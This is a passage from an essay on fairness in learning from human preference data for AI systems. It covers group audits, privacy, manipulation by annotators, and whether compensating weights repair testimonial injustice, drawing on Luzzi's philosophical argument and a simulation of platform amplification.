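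That would also reduce the need to collect sensitive data. Gowaikar and colleagues point out that their measures require only an anonymous identifier showing which answers came from the same person. Many well-known datasets lack even this, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant dataset. With only these identifiers, an auditor could find that the model serves three in ten people badly, but would need more information about those people to tell whether they shared a religion or a region.

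Personalisation needs data too. PAFO doesn't require a user's group after training, but it does use her identifier and past choices, which may reveal her religion or politics almost as clearly as if she had stated them. A developer could ask a sample of volunteers for their backgrounds, use the answers only for audits, and store them separately from the system that serves users. Even published averages could identify someone in a very small group.

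Helping badly served groups can also give too much influence to people who answer carelessly or in bad faith. Suppose three people who click at random form a group, and the learner minimises the largest group loss. Their loss can't fall below 0.69, and any gap between two scores raises it. The learner would therefore do best by shrinking every gap to zero and learning nothing from anybody. Measuring each group's shortfall prevents this, because the random clickers' loss is already as low as their inconsistency allows.

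People who lie consistently are harder to detect. Mehestan scaling includes a step designed to resist manipulation by malicious voters, but it came with a much larger error on the joke ratings. Separate scores limit the harm because false reports mostly affect the answers the liars themselves receive. Restoring a person's credibility doesn't oblige the system to do what she asks, since a developer can believe that someone sincerely wants instructions for a weapon and still not provide them.

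### Whether a compensating weight repairs the injustice

A developer who discovers that a learner underrates group B could leave the low β in place and multiply the weight of each member's answers by 6.8. Each member would then have a weight of 2.20, the same as a member of group A, and the group would regain its 30% share of influence. However, the learner would still rate group B's members as poor reporters.

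*Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices* (Luzzi, 2023) describes a similar case between two people. Kelly, a Black lawyer with an upper-class accent, tells a colleague, Alex, that a defendant must be withholding information. Alex is prejudiced against Black people and in favour of upper-class people. The two prejudices happen to be equally strong, so Alex gives Kelly exactly the credibility that the evidence supports and believes what Kelly says.

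Luzzi argues that Alex still does Kelly a testimonial injustice. Another colleague, Parker, reaches the same judgement without prejudice and has plainly treated Kelly better. If Alex had held only the prejudice against Black people, everyone would agree that Kelly was wronged, and it would be strange if a second prejudice undid that wrong. Luzzi suggests that the wrong is letting prejudice influence the judgement at all, whether or not the speaker ends up with too little credibility.

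Luzzi responds to the objection that Kelly loses nothing and will never notice by comparing the case to password theft. A thief who steals someone's passwords and offers them for sale wrongs the owner, even if no one buys them and the owner's life goes on as before.

Luzzi's answer to a related objection suggests that the argument need not condemn Fricker's own remedy, which is for hearers to compensate for their prejudices. In Luzzi's case, another moral flaw in Alex restores Kelly's credibility, whereas Fricker's virtuous hearer raises a speaker's credibility because she has reason to think that prejudice has lowered it.

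By that standard, the 6.8 weight may be defensible if the developer chose it after finding that group B's members report faithfully. It would be much closer to Alex's case if the low β came from a prejudiced assumption that group B is careless, and the extra weight from a romantic belief that its members are unusually authentic. The two systems could contain identical numbers, so an audit of influence alone couldn't distinguish them, but the developer's records of why it chose each number might.

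Even a well-motivated weight only offsets the effect of the learner's misjudgement, without correcting the misjudgement itself. The learner would still predict group B's answers badly, and anyone who used its reliability scores for another purpose, such as deciding whom to hire, would repeat the original mistake. Luzzi makes a similar point about Alex, whose prejudices would lead to wrong judgements about a Black speaker without an upper-class accent.

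The correction is also fragile. If somebody later fixes group B's β but forgets to remove the extra weight, the group's share of influence jumps from 30% to 74%. Separate scores avoid this because they remove the reason for the low β. Where they aren't practical, extra weight can still protect group B while the developer collects enough answers to estimate what its members want.

Quaresmini and colleagues simulated the effects of such a boost over time among 100 people in two equal groups who influenced one another's opinions on a platform. When the platform repeatedly amplified one group, attention became more sharply divided by group. Opinions spread out more overall, but the two groups' opinions moved closer together. Amplifying a random half of the people made attention even more unequal, but didn't systematically divide it by group. The boosts weren't correcting any earlier deficit,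 so the simulation doesn't show that compensation fails. But it gives developers a reason to keep checking several measures after changing a group's weight, since one can improve while another gets worse.
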